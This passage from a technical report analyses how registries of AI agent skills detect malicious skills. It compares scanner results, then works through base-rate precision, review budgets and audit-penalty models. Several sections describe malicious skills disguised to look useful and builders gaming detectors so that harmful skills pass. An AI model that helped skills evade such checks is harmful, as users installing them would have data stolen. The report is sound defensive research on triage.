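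The benign skills probably explain much of this result. Bhardwaj generated them to contain nothing that looked malicious, whereas real skills routinely run programs and connect to the network. Bhardwaj calls this a main threat to the result and says that benign skills from real installations would be a harder test. The malicious examples were also simple, and each contained only one type of attack.

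The word classifier failed differently. On skills from unfamiliar sources, it still caught nearly all the malicious ones but also flagged most of the benign ones. It had apparently learned what skills in its training sources looked like and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious. Repeated templates were not the main cause. When Wang and colleagues prevented malicious skills with similar structures from appearing in both the training and test sets, the classifier's overall score fell only from 0.932 to 0.916, whereas it fell to 0.665 on held-out sources. Hou and Yang's classifier had a similar weakness on skills by new authors.

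The other three detectors are fixed tools that Wang and colleagues did not train, so no source was "unseen" to them in the same sense. Cisco's fall from 6.5% to 2.5% shows that it did worse on a different mix of skills, but not whether builders had adapted to it.

These results also understate what the commercial tools can do, because Wang and colleagues gave each scanner only the skill's main instruction file, without accompanying scripts, and did not use language models. Yang and colleagues tested the rules-only versions of Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector under the same blocking rules, but on different skills and with the accompanying files. Cisco's scanner caught 36.1% of malicious skills and SkillSpector caught 52.0%.

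### Detectors that use language models

Adding a language model improves the results considerably. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, including four that registries use, on 886 malicious skills and 591 benign ones. They ran each detector that needs a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result across these three models.

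| Detector | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own rules | No | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | No | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco | No | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco | Yes | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | No | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Yes | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
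| skill-vetter | Yes | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The best scanner overall was skill-vetter, a written procedure that a coding agent follows to review a skill. With Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones, but no registry in the study used it.

Language models help most when the harmful part of a skill is in ordinary prose. In one data set of such skills, Cisco's rules alone caught 7.5% of the malicious ones, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%. The rules' low catch rate supports the expectation that matching word and code patterns works less well on instructions than on programs.

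Better results did not require a more expensive model. Running skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6 and 51 cents with GPT-5.4. Scanning a registry of 65,175 skills would cost about $76 with Qwen3.6 and $33,000 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills but wrongly flagged 30.8% of the benign ones, nearly five times as many as Qwen3.6.

The test skills were probably easier to classify than those on a live registry. Researchers had constructed 643 of the 886 malicious skills for earlier benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues kept their original labels. The rest came from real registries, where earlier studies had called 350 skills malicious. Yang and colleagues confirmed 243 of these, reclassified 53 as benign, and left out 54 that were risky without being malicious or had unclear intent. This review made the labels more reliable but removed borderline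 cases that a registry still has to decide.

Scores were generally lower and more variable on the real skills. On one set, Tencent's detector, AI-Infra-Guard, had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. A registry that changed the model behind its detector could therefore lose most of its protection against real malicious skills, even if the detector's score on a constructed benchmark changed little.

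The test may also understate false-positive rates. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published results for 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. Unless a large part of ClawHub is malicious, SkillSpector must wrongly flag a far larger share of skills there than the 7.0% to 22.2% in the test. The registry may run it with a different model, and the benign test skills may have been unusually easy to recognise. The number of false alarms reviewers can tolerate depends on how rare malicious skills are.

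Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 of the findings that led detectors to wrongly flag skills, and 36% concerned access to passwords, keys or other local data. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how such a skill logs in. The detectors identified sensitive actions but often failed to determine whether the skill's purpose justified them.

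*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) tested a language-model detector on 134,934 skills from three registries. The detector first selects the passages most likely to influence an agent, and a larger model then judges only those. Two reviewers read 359 flagged skills in full and agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive security tools and 27 were false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121, about a third.

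On a smaller sample with 65 malicious skills, the new detector caught 62, SkillSpector 13 and Cisco's scanner 10. This comparison favours the new detector, because the sample included only skills that the study's own methods had flagged. The paper describes the other two as keyword scanners, which suggests that they were run without language models. The results still confirm that live registries contained malicious skills that those two scanners missed.

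### Ordinary error and deliberate gaming

These studies mainly measure ordinary error. The phone-call skill was not built to deceive anyone, and neither were most of the benign skills that SkillFortify flagged. None of the studies let builders see a verdict, change their skills and resubmit them. Wang and colleagues state that their comparison of scanners does not test evasion.

When a detector misses a malicious skill, the cause is often a weakness in the detector rather than any special effort by the builder. In tests by Yang and colleagues, detectors that use language models missed a malicious skill 1,243 times, counting each model's run separately. In about three-quarters of those cases, the detector had found something suspicious but dismissed it or rated it too minor to block the skill. It found nothing in about a fifth, and in the rest the label was wrong.

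Yang and colleagues reduced some of these errors by rewriting skill-vetter's instructions in light of its mistakes. Skill-vetter's average F1 score improved in eight of nine tests, by up to 22.7 percentage points. The improvement may not last once builders know the new instructions, because a detector that treats a sensitive action as acceptable when it fits the skill's purpose relies partly on the builder's description of that purpose.

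The closest evidence of deliberate deception comes from Etteib and colleagues. Of their 131 malicious skills, 49 were openly malicious and 82 were disguised as useful tools. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the larger model in their detector, was given each skill in full, it detected 44 of the open ones (90%) but only 37 of the disguised ones (45%). Selecting passages first raised the number of disguised skills detected to 68 (83%). These percentages are probably too high, because a skill was counted only if at least one of the two methods flagged it.

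Disguise clearly made the skills harder for that model to recognise, but the builders may not have had scanners in mind. A malicious skill has to look useful or nobody will install it, so its builder would disguise it even on a registry with no checks. A researcher would need evidence that the builder designed the skill to get a low-risk rating before calling this evasion of triage.

A detector that catches most of the real malicious skills in the benchmarks may do worse against builders who have learned what it looks for. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, registries began scanning skills automatically after reports that malicious ones were spreading. Some of the benchmarks' real malicious skills come from studies published in February 2026, so their builders may have faced weak checks or none. Researchers have got harmful skills past scanners in laboratory tests, but those tests cannot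 show how often builders succeed on a live registry.

A registry could investigate this with records it already has. On ClawHub, 41.32% of the June listings had more than one version, according to Xiong and Zhang. The registry could look for skills it had flagged that later received a better rating, and have reviewers check whether the builder had removed the risk or only changed how the skill looked. It would also have to link new accounts to old ones where possible, since a builder can republish the same skill under another name. The dataset from Koc and colleagues can't answer the question because it contains only the latest version of each skill.

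## How rarity and error costs decide whether a flag is useful

In several benchmarks for skill scanners, at least half of the skills were malicious. The share on a live registry is probably far smaller, and that difference alone can change a detector's flags from mostly right to nearly always wrong. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, gives the size of this effect.

### Bayes' rule applied to triage

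As before, b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. A share s·b of all deployments is harmful and flagged, and a share f·(1 − b) is harmless and flagged, which gives the formula for precision:

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Dividing the harmful part by the harmless part gives the odds that a flagged deployment is harmful:

odds after a flag = (s / f) × b / (1 − b)

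A flag therefore multiplies the odds of harm by s/f, whatever the base rate. With the rates from Xiong and Zhang's audit, the multiplier for ClawHub's language-model scanner is 61.06/18.72, or about 3.3. About 39% of the audited skills deserved a flag, so the scanner's precision was 67%. If only 0.5% had deserved one, its precision would have been 1.6%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

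*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that detects computer break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting the result.

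He then imagines a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, its precision is 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls slightly, to 58%. But if it catches everything and raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. If every ten records count as one event, the officer would then get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concludes that the ability to avoid false alarms limits such a detector much more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

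In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors built to recognise known attacks could reach a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000. By 2000 he had found test results that came close, although several other detectors raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms. He also describes his base rate as subjective, and a registry with a higher base rate can tolerate more false alarms. If 0.5% of deployments were harmful, a detector that caught them all would reach the same 66% precision with a false-positive rate of 0.25%.

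### Two detectors on a registry of 100,000

Suppose a registry has 100,000 deployments, of which 500 are harmful, and can choose between two detectors. The *broad detector* matches ClawHub's language-model scanner, with 61.06% sensitivity and 81.28% specificity. The *narrow detector* matches ClawHub's static analysis, with 21.67% sensitivity and 95.38% specificity. These rates are only illustrative, because that audit's standard for a flag covered more than malice. The last column shows the broad detector after builders of harmful deployments learn to evade it and its sensitivity falls to 20%.

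| | Broad | Narrow | Broad, after gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, flagged | 305 | 108 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged | 18,626 | 4,597 | 18,626 |
| Harmful, missed | 195 | 392 | 400 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Harmful share of those passed | 0.24% | 0.41% | 0.49% |

Once builders game the detector, a flagged deployment is about as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random. It flags 20% of harmful deployments and 18.72% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.07. If sensitivity fell to 18.72%, the multiplier would be 1 and a flag would carry no information.

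The registry could easily fail to notice the evasion. The number of flags drops by only about 1%, from 18,931 to 18,726, because nearly all of them were false alarms. Reviewers who read every flagged deployment would see confirmed cases fall from 305 to 100, but the same drop would occur if two-thirds of the harmful builders had given up. To tell whether builders are evading the flags or have given up, somebody has to look at deployments that passed.

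A very low false-positive rate raises precision far more than a modest gain in sensitivity does. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious ones, almost the same share as the narrow detector, but flagged only four benign ones. At those rates, it would raise about 100 false alarms on the imaginary registry instead of 4,597, and its precision would be 52%. Four errors are too few to measure the false-positive rate well, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. It could also be much lower on a real registry. In the ClawHub audit, VirusTotal flagged 15.5% of the skills that did not deserve a flag, though that audit used a broader standard for what deserved one.

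A registry can also calculate a ceiling on precision without knowing a detector's sensitivity. Precision equals sensitivity times the base rate, divided by the share of deployments flagged. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share flagged. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of ClawHub skills. Even if it caught every malicious skill, malicious skills would be at most 2.2 times as common in that group as in the whole catalogue. Yang and colleagues also found that SkillSpector reported at least one problem of low severity or above in 91.4% of skills. Such a warning can raise the probability that a skill is malicious to at most 1.1 times the base rate.

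### When a review is worth its cost

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless. A registry can choose between the two by comparing their costs.

Let p be the probability that a deployment is harmful, given everything the registry knows about it. Let C be the cost of a review and L the *avoidable loss*, meaning the harm that a review would prevent if the deployment were harmful. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful deployments, L is 80% of what a perfect review would prevent. A review costs C for certain and saves p·L on average, so it is worthwhile when

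p·L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If the avoidable loss is 200 times the cost of a review, the cut-off for reviewing a deployment is a 1/200, or 0.5%, chance of harm. Among the deployments the broad detector flags, 1.6% are harmful, so they are well worth reviewing even though about 98% of the reviews find nothing. Among those it passes, only 0.24% are harmful, so they are not worth reviewing. After builders game the detector, the harm rate in the flagged group is only just above the cut-off.

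If one review costs 1 unit, reviewing all the broad detector's flags costs 18,931 and saves 305 × 200, or about 61,000, for a net gain of about 42,000. The narrow detector has higher precision but gains only about 17,000, because it misses so many harmful deployments. It has the larger net gain only if the avoidable loss is less than about 72 times the cost of a review. After builders game the detector, the broad detector's net gain shrinks to roughly 1,300.

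A flag affects the decision only if the cut-off lies between the probability of harm for flagged deployments and the probability for those that passed. For the broad detector, that happens when the avoidable loss is between 62 and 416 times the cost of a review. Below that range, even flagged deployments aren't worth reviewing, and above it, the registry should review everything. After builders game the detector, the range narrows to between 187 and 203, so the flag is useful only to a registry whose costs fall within it.

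### When there are too few reviewers

Registries don't always have time for every worthwhile review. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), three experts rechecked 7,787 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, that earlier datasets had labelled malicious. This took about 287 hours in total, or 2.2 minutes per package, and they read only the places where tools had found sensitive operations. At that pace, reviewing the broad detector's flags would take about 700 hours.

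Suppose the registry can carry out only 1,000 reviews. If it picks them at random from the flagged deployments, it finds about 16 harmful ones with the broad detector, 23 with the narrow one, and five with the broad one after builders game it, which is no better than picking at random from the whole registry. The narrow detector is now the better choice, although it was worth less than half as much when reviews were unlimited.

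Ranking can help much more than switching detectors. Suppose the broad detector also gives each deployment a score, and 90 of the 305 harmful deployments it flags are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. By reviewing those 1,000 first, the registry would find 90 harmful deployments instead of 16 for the same number of reviews. The label alone can't help reviewers decide where to start, because it is the same for all 18,931 flagged deployments.

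A useful ranking needs a finely graded score. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, asked several language models for the probability that each skill was malicious. The answers took only 13 to 60 different values, so many skills tied. To catch 99% of the malicious skills in the main test, the models also had to flag 87% to 100% of the benign ones. A small model the researchers trained to give a continuous score had to flag only 22.6% of the benign skills.

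The score also has to measure the right thing. *SkillsMetric* (2026) used a static scanner to score 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75% of them. Manual review found that most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, such as tools for testing a company's defences. A registry that reviewed the highest scores first would spend most of its first reviews on tools that contain dangerous-looking commands for good reasons.

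If every review costs the same, the review rule implies that a registry should rank deployments by p·L, the expected avoidable loss. A deployment with a 0.4% chance of being harmful and 100,000 users may deserve a review before one with a 2% chance and 50 users. Downloads on ClawHub are concentrated enough for this to matter. The top 1% of listings, about 650 skills, account for 21.36% of all downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang. The ranking uses popularity only to estimate how many people a harmful skill could affect, not how likely a skill is to be harmful.

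### What a low-risk label tells a user

A pass from the broad detector is only weak evidence that a deployment is harmless. Of the deployments it passes, 99.76% are harmless, but so are 99.5% of all deployments on the registry. When builders game the detector, 99.51% of the deployments it passes are still harmless. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse: when intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector is.

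Over 99% of deployments with this label can therefore be harmless even when the detector misses 400 of the 500 harmful deployments. The risk also grows with the number of deployments a person installs. Someone who picks 50 at random from those the broad detector passed has about an 11% chance of getting at least one that is harmful. After builders game the detector, the chance is 22%, the same as with no triage.

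A pass can increase harm if it makes people less careful. The broad detector roughly halves the share of deployments that are harmful, from 0.5% to 0.24%. If a pass leads users to install twice as many deployments, or to give each one twice as much access to valuable data, the benefit disappears. Once builders game the detector, a 2% increase would cancel it. The size of this effect is unknown because none of the scanner studies measured how users respond to a pass.

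### How many false alarms reviewers tolerate

The review rule depends on reviewers examining the thousandth flag as carefully as the first, and Axelsson doubted that they would. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He takes these studies to suggest that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. By that standard, reviewers would stop trusting both imaginary detectors, since about 98% of their flags are false. The comparison is imperfect because a plant operator has to interrupt other work to respond to an alarm, whereas a registry's reviewer reads submissions as a job and may expect most of them to be harmless.

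Administrators of software package repositories have asked for false-positive rates near zero, and Xiong and Zhang cite earlier work in which the tested detectors did not achieve this. The volume of uploads helps explain the request. In *MalGuard* (2025), researchers collected all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI, the main public Python package repository, in just over five weeks. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 16 false alarms a day, compared with about three packages a day that the researchers confirmed as malicious.

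Repeated false alarms can teach people to dismiss a whole category of warnings. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports scan results for a library of skills for researchers, in which three rules produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. These rules flag skills that both read a setting from the computer and contact the network. The library's maintainers consider this pattern a systematic false positive, because a skill does both when it logs in to its own service. They did not dismiss a fourth rule that also has "exfiltration" in its name, because one of its findings had been genuine, but a tired reviewer might have ignored all four. The maintainers were judging their own library, so this example illustrates the problem but is not independent evidence of how often such flags are wrong.

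### Why low precision doesn't make triage worthless

A detector can be worth running even if 98% of its flags are wrong. As the cost comparison shows, a review can be worthwhile even when it will probably find nothing. A cheap automated second check can also remove most of the false alarms before a person sees them.

Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the harmful deployments that the broad detector flags and clears 95% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 275 harmful deployments and 931 harmless ones, so precision would rise from 1.6% to about 23%. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill on having a language model compare flagged skills with the projects around them, or a fifth of a cent when they reused stored parts of the prompts. At those prices, checking all 18,931 flags would cost between $40 and $184.

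A similar approach has worked on real skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with 98,380 skills from two registries. Static analysis, with help from a language model, flagged 4,287. The researchers ran these in isolated containers, where 762 did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 of those as malicious. The confirmed skills made up fewer than 4% of those flagged by static analysis, but about 21% of those reviewed by hand. Nobody checked the 94,093 skills that static analysis had passed, so the number of malicious ones it missed is unknown.

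Filtering flags through a second check can't recover those misses, and it adds more. On skills from unfamiliar sources, Huang and colleagues' detector could catch 99% of the malicious ones only by flagging about half of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 0.9% of the benign skills but caught only about 43% of the malicious ones. If a registry used GPT-5.5 to filter the other detector's flags, it would catch no more than 43%. With 500 harmful deployments in 100,000, the filter would cut reviews from about 50,700 to at most 1,100, and harmful deployments found from 495 to at most about 214. A registry that can do only a few thousand reviews would find more harmful deployments with the filter. If the avoidable loss is 200 times the cost of a review, a registry with unlimited reviewers would do slightly better without it.

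Some detectors have achieved high precision on rare threats without a separate filter. MalGuard flagged 144 of 64,348 PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them (78%) as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were harmless demonstrations uploaded as tests. In *MalSkills*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 150,108 agent skills with a system that combines fixed rules and a language model. The system flagged 620 skills, and they confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious. Both detectors must have had false-positive rates below 0.2%. How many malicious packages and skills they missed is unknown.

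### How rare harmful deployments are

The example assumes a base rate of 0.5%, but published estimates for agent skills vary widely. The table shows four of them and the precision the broad detector would have at each.

| Estimate | Malicious share | Precision of the broad detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, as relabelled by Yang and colleagues: 95 of 98,380 | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| Liu and colleagues: 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | 0.52% |
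| Wang and colleagues: 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% | 0.86% |
| ClawHub audit recounted by Koc and colleagues: 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | 31% |

With a cut-off of 0.5%, the broad detector's flags are worth reviewing only if the base rate is above about 0.15%. The original count of 157 malicious skills puts the base rate just above that level, and the relabelled count of 95 puts it below. Both counts cover the same set of skills, but Yang and colleagues got the lower one by counting only skills designed to compromise their users. A small change in the definition of harm can determine whether a flag is worth reviewing.

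The three lower figures are minimums, since each counts only malicious skills that a detector flagged and a person confirmed. Duplicates can inflate a count. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub but counts the same skill again when it reappears under another name or author. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from another collection of 703 malicious skills, 193 were left. A single group or person can also raise the rate substantially. One was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, so the base rate would have been less than half as high without those skills.

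Android malware researchers face the same uncertainty, even after many years of work. Kan and colleagues cite estimates of the malicious share of Android apps that range from about 6% to 16.3%. They also note that malware is a small minority of Android apps but the majority in some data on downloaded programs, so a base rate from one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

A registry can't reliably work out its base rate from the number of flags either. In the example, the broad detector flags 18.93% of all deployments, and it would flag 18.72% even if none were harmful. The estimate depends on that difference of about 0.2 percentage points. If the true false-positive rate were 18.82% instead of 18.72%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of 0.26% instead of 0.5%. The audit used to estimate these rates only narrowed the false-positive rate to between about 13% and 24%.

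Reviewing a random sample of all deployments, flagged or not, avoids this problem but takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If the base rate were 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five harmful deployments, but finding five would also be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The broad detector's precision would rise from about 0.5% to 4% across that range.

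## What audits and penalties can deter

Reviewing a random sample of deployments helps a registry estimate how many are harmful. It can also change how builders behave if the registry penalises those it catches. An *audit* checks whether a feature is true for some submissions, with a penalty if it is false. In models of strategic classification without audits, a feature that is very easy to fake is almost useless. With audits, builders who fake it risk a penalty, so the feature can stay informative even if it is still easy to fake.

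### The price of a false claim

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the standard model. The decision-maker publishes a scoring rule and, for each feature that people can fake, the probability p of detecting a fake. The *stakes*, Δ, are the difference between a person's payoff from acceptance and their payoff if an audit exposes the fake. If acceptance is worth 1 and a penalized faker ends up with −1, Δ is 2.

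The *risk-adjusted price* of a fake is then the cost of faking plus pΔ. In the paper's example, a loan applicant falls short of the lender's threshold and can reach it in four ways. The table shows the price of each when Δ is 2.

| Way to reach the threshold | No audits | p = 0.05 | p = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie about assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Lie about income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
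| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The applicant lies about assets when audits detect 5% of fakes but earns the credential when audits detect 40%, even though neither lying nor studying has become harder.

In general, audits deter a fake when

pΔ ≥ D,

where D is the gain from faking over the best alternative, before counting the risk of detection. For the lie about assets, D is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a detection rate of 20% is enough. For the lie about income, D is 0.3 and 15% is enough. Only the product of p and Δ matters to the applicant, so a lender could halve the detection rate and double the stakes with the same effect.

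This assumes that applicants know the detection rate. If the lender keeps the rate secret and applicants underestimate it, the same audits deter fewer of them.

Audits help most when a feature is informative, easy to fake and limited in range. In the earlier example of a safety score with a maximum of 10, no fixed threshold could separate good skills from bad ones once faking a point cost only 0.1. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that in such a case, free and error-free audits recover all the information the feature could provide. If the scale had no maximum, the decision-maker might be able to raise the threshold instead, and audits would add little.

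### A builder with no honest route

The builder of a skill designed to steal data cannot honestly qualify for the low-risk tier. The builder's best alternative to faking is to give up, which is worth 0, so D is the value of acceptance minus the cost of faking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance is worth 1 to such a builder and faking reduces that gain by 0.2, so D is 0.8. If the registry can impose a penalty of 1 on top of the lost acceptance, Δ is 2 and, by the formula, the detection rate must reach 40%. But the builder may have a *disposable identity*, an account it can abandon and replace at no loss. Detection then takes away only the acceptance, so Δ falls to 1 and the detection rate must reach 80%.

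The next table extends the calculation to other penalties and to a thief for whom acceptance is worth 10.

| Penalty beyond losing acceptance | Detection rate needed if acceptance is worth 1 | Detection rate needed if acceptance is worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (disposable identity) | 80% | 98% |
| 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 3 | 20% | 75% |
| 7 | 10% | 58% |

A penalty that easily deters a builder with a modest gain may barely affect one who expects to steal a lot.

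These are detection rates, and audits don't detect every fake. If reviewers recognise 60% of false claims, a registry needs to audit two-thirds of submissions to detect 40% of fakes. Even auditing every submission would detect only 60%, which is less than the 80% needed to deter the builder with the disposable identity.

Such a builder can also try again. At a detection rate of 70%, an attempt costs 0.2 and succeeds 30% of the time, for an average profit of 0.1. A builder who keeps submitting will get through after about 3.3 attempts on average. The audits stop 70% of the attempts without keeping the builder out. (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model a single round and leave repeated attempts aside.)

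Some people have more to lose than others. If the detection rate is the same for everyone, audits deter only those whose stakes are at least D/p. Because audits cost money, the best detection rate often leaves some people undeterred, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that the remaining gaming does not mean the audits have failed. A lender can reasonably accept some gaming, but on a skill registry the people with the least to lose are likely to include the anonymous thieves whom its operators most want to stop.

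### Choosing which claims to check

A registry with a fixed number of audits has to decide where to use them. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) studies this problem for social services, where an agency knows some facts about each applicant and relies on the applicant for others. In the paper's model, applicants lose nothing by lying unless they fail an audit, in which case they lose the benefit, worth 1, and pay a fine c. The paper proves that without audits, an agency with a fixed scoring formula can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring everything applicants report about themselves.

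If everyone who scores above a threshold gets the benefit, the agency's best policy is to skip any report that must be true given what it already knows and audit any that must be false. It should spread its remaining audits with equal probability over the *suspicious* reports, meaning those above the threshold that could have come from somebody who belongs below it. Every lie that clears the threshold earns the same benefit, so if the agency audited some suspicious reports less often, liars would submit those.

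The average gain from a lie is 1 − (1 + c)·p, where p is the chance of an audit. Lying has no average gain once p(1 + c) reaches 1. This is the condition pΔ ≥ D again, with D = 1 and Δ = 1 + c. A registry that can audit 250 of 1,000 suspicious declarations would need a fine of at least three times the value of acceptance.

Identifying suspicious reports can be NP-hard, but the policy is easy to carry out whenever the agency can quickly tell whether a report might be false.

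Choosing whom to audit is harder when only a fixed number of top scorers are accepted. A registry that reviews only its 1,000 riskiest-looking deployments is in this position, because whether one deployment passes depends on the scores of the others. Estornell and colleagues show that finding the best audit policy is then NP-hard even with four applicants. Auditing accepted applicants at random is a reasonable substitute. It removes any gain from lying if (1 + c) times the share audited is at least 1, where c is the fine divided by the value of acceptance. If 99,000 deployments pass and the registry can audit 1,000 of them, the fine must be at least 98 times the value of acceptance to meet this condition.

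It is also hard to determine whether builders can still gain by lying under the best policy. With either a threshold or a fixed number of places, calculating the remaining incentive to lie is #P-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to difficult logic puzzles. But Estornell and colleagues show that an agency can often estimate the incentive well by simulation, and can calculate it exactly for some common scoring formulas.

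### When everyone lies at once

Estornell and colleagues ask whether one person would gain by lying while everyone else is honest. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) instead judge an audit policy by the worst stable pattern of behaviour it allows.

The difference matters because false claims can lower the chance that any one claim is audited. Suppose a registry has 1,000 builders, half of them entitled to the low-risk tier. The low-risk tier is worth 2 to a builder, the high-risk tier is worth 1, and the penalty for a false claim is 4. The registry can audit 200 claims.

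With 200 audits, the chance of being audited is 40% if only the 500 entitled builders claim the low-risk tier. A liar would then get 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4 on average, less than the 1 they would get by being honest. If all 1,000 builders claim the tier, the chance falls to 20% and a liar gets 1.2 on average. So 200 audits are enough to keep builders honest if they already are, but too few to stop the lying if every unentitled builder lies.

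Das and colleagues prove that universal lying is stable under every audit policy if the number of audits is no more than

number of builders × (extra value of the top tier / penalty).

Here the limit is 1,000 × 1/4, or 250 audits. With 260 audits, the chance of being audited would be 26% even if everyone claimed the low-risk tier, and lying would bring only 0.96. Doubling the penalty would halve the limit to 125 audits.

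Some real penalties are large compared with the gain from breaking the rule. Das and colleagues cite Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the maximum fee, evasion becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection reaches about 5%. They also cite Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the whole turnover were profit, deterrence would require detection rates of 10% to 20%. Both penalties deter only if the authority can collect them.

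### When builders have several claims to fake

Auditing one claim may not deter a builder who can fake another. Suppose each builder could reach the low-risk tier by faking either of two features, and the pair differs from builder to builder. The registry deters a builder only if it audits both features often enough. If it can audit only 30 of 60 features, it must choose the 30 that include both features for as many builders as possible, and there are more than 10¹⁷ possible sets.

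Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this problem is NP-hard. It is hard because the options overlap and the number of audits is capped at the same time. If the registry can instead buy any number of audits at a set price each, an efficient method finds the allocation that deters the most harm for the money. The problem is also manageable when there are few features to audit, as on a registry that asks builders for a handful of declarations.

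The registry must also learn how much builders gain from faking. It can experiment with different audit rates, but it never sees what a deterred builder would have done. In the worst case, even with a single feature, the total loss from imperfect audit rates grows as the number of submissions to the power of two-thirds. With 1,000 times as many submissions, the total loss is about 100 times as large, so the average loss per submission falls to about a tenth.

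### False accusations

Audits can also harm honest builders through wrongful accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, these rise in proportion to the detection rate. Suppose an audit policy is one-twentieth as likely to accuse an honest builder as to catch a fake. At the 40% detection rate that deters the thief when Δ is 2, it would accuse 2% of honest builders. In the imaginary registry of 100,000 deployments, each from a different builder and 500 of them harmful, that is 1,990 honest builders. Raising the detection rate to 80% would double that number to 3,980 without deterring anyone else.

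The best level of auditing is therefore usually the lowest one that deters faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at that level if, in effect, the harmful builders that audits deter outnumber the honest ones they accuse. The imaginary registry doesn't meet that condition, because harmful builders are so rare. If it weighed missed harmful deployments and false accusations equally, it would do best with no audits. Even before counting their cost, audits are worthwhile only if the registry considers a missed harmful deployment at least four times as bad as a false accusation.

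Heavier penalties reduce the number of false accusations but make each one worse. With Δ at 8, a 10% detection rate deters the same thief. The registry would then accuse about 500 honest builders instead of 1,990, but each would lose four times as much. A company that doesn't bear this harm will prefer the heaviest penalty allowed and very few checks, an approach associated with economist Gary Becker's 1960s work on crime. If the harm is taken into account and grows faster than the penalty, a moderate penalty with more checks is better. In the version of the model that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti solve in full, a larger gain from faking raises the best detection rate but doesn't change the best penalty.

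### Claims that an audit can't settle

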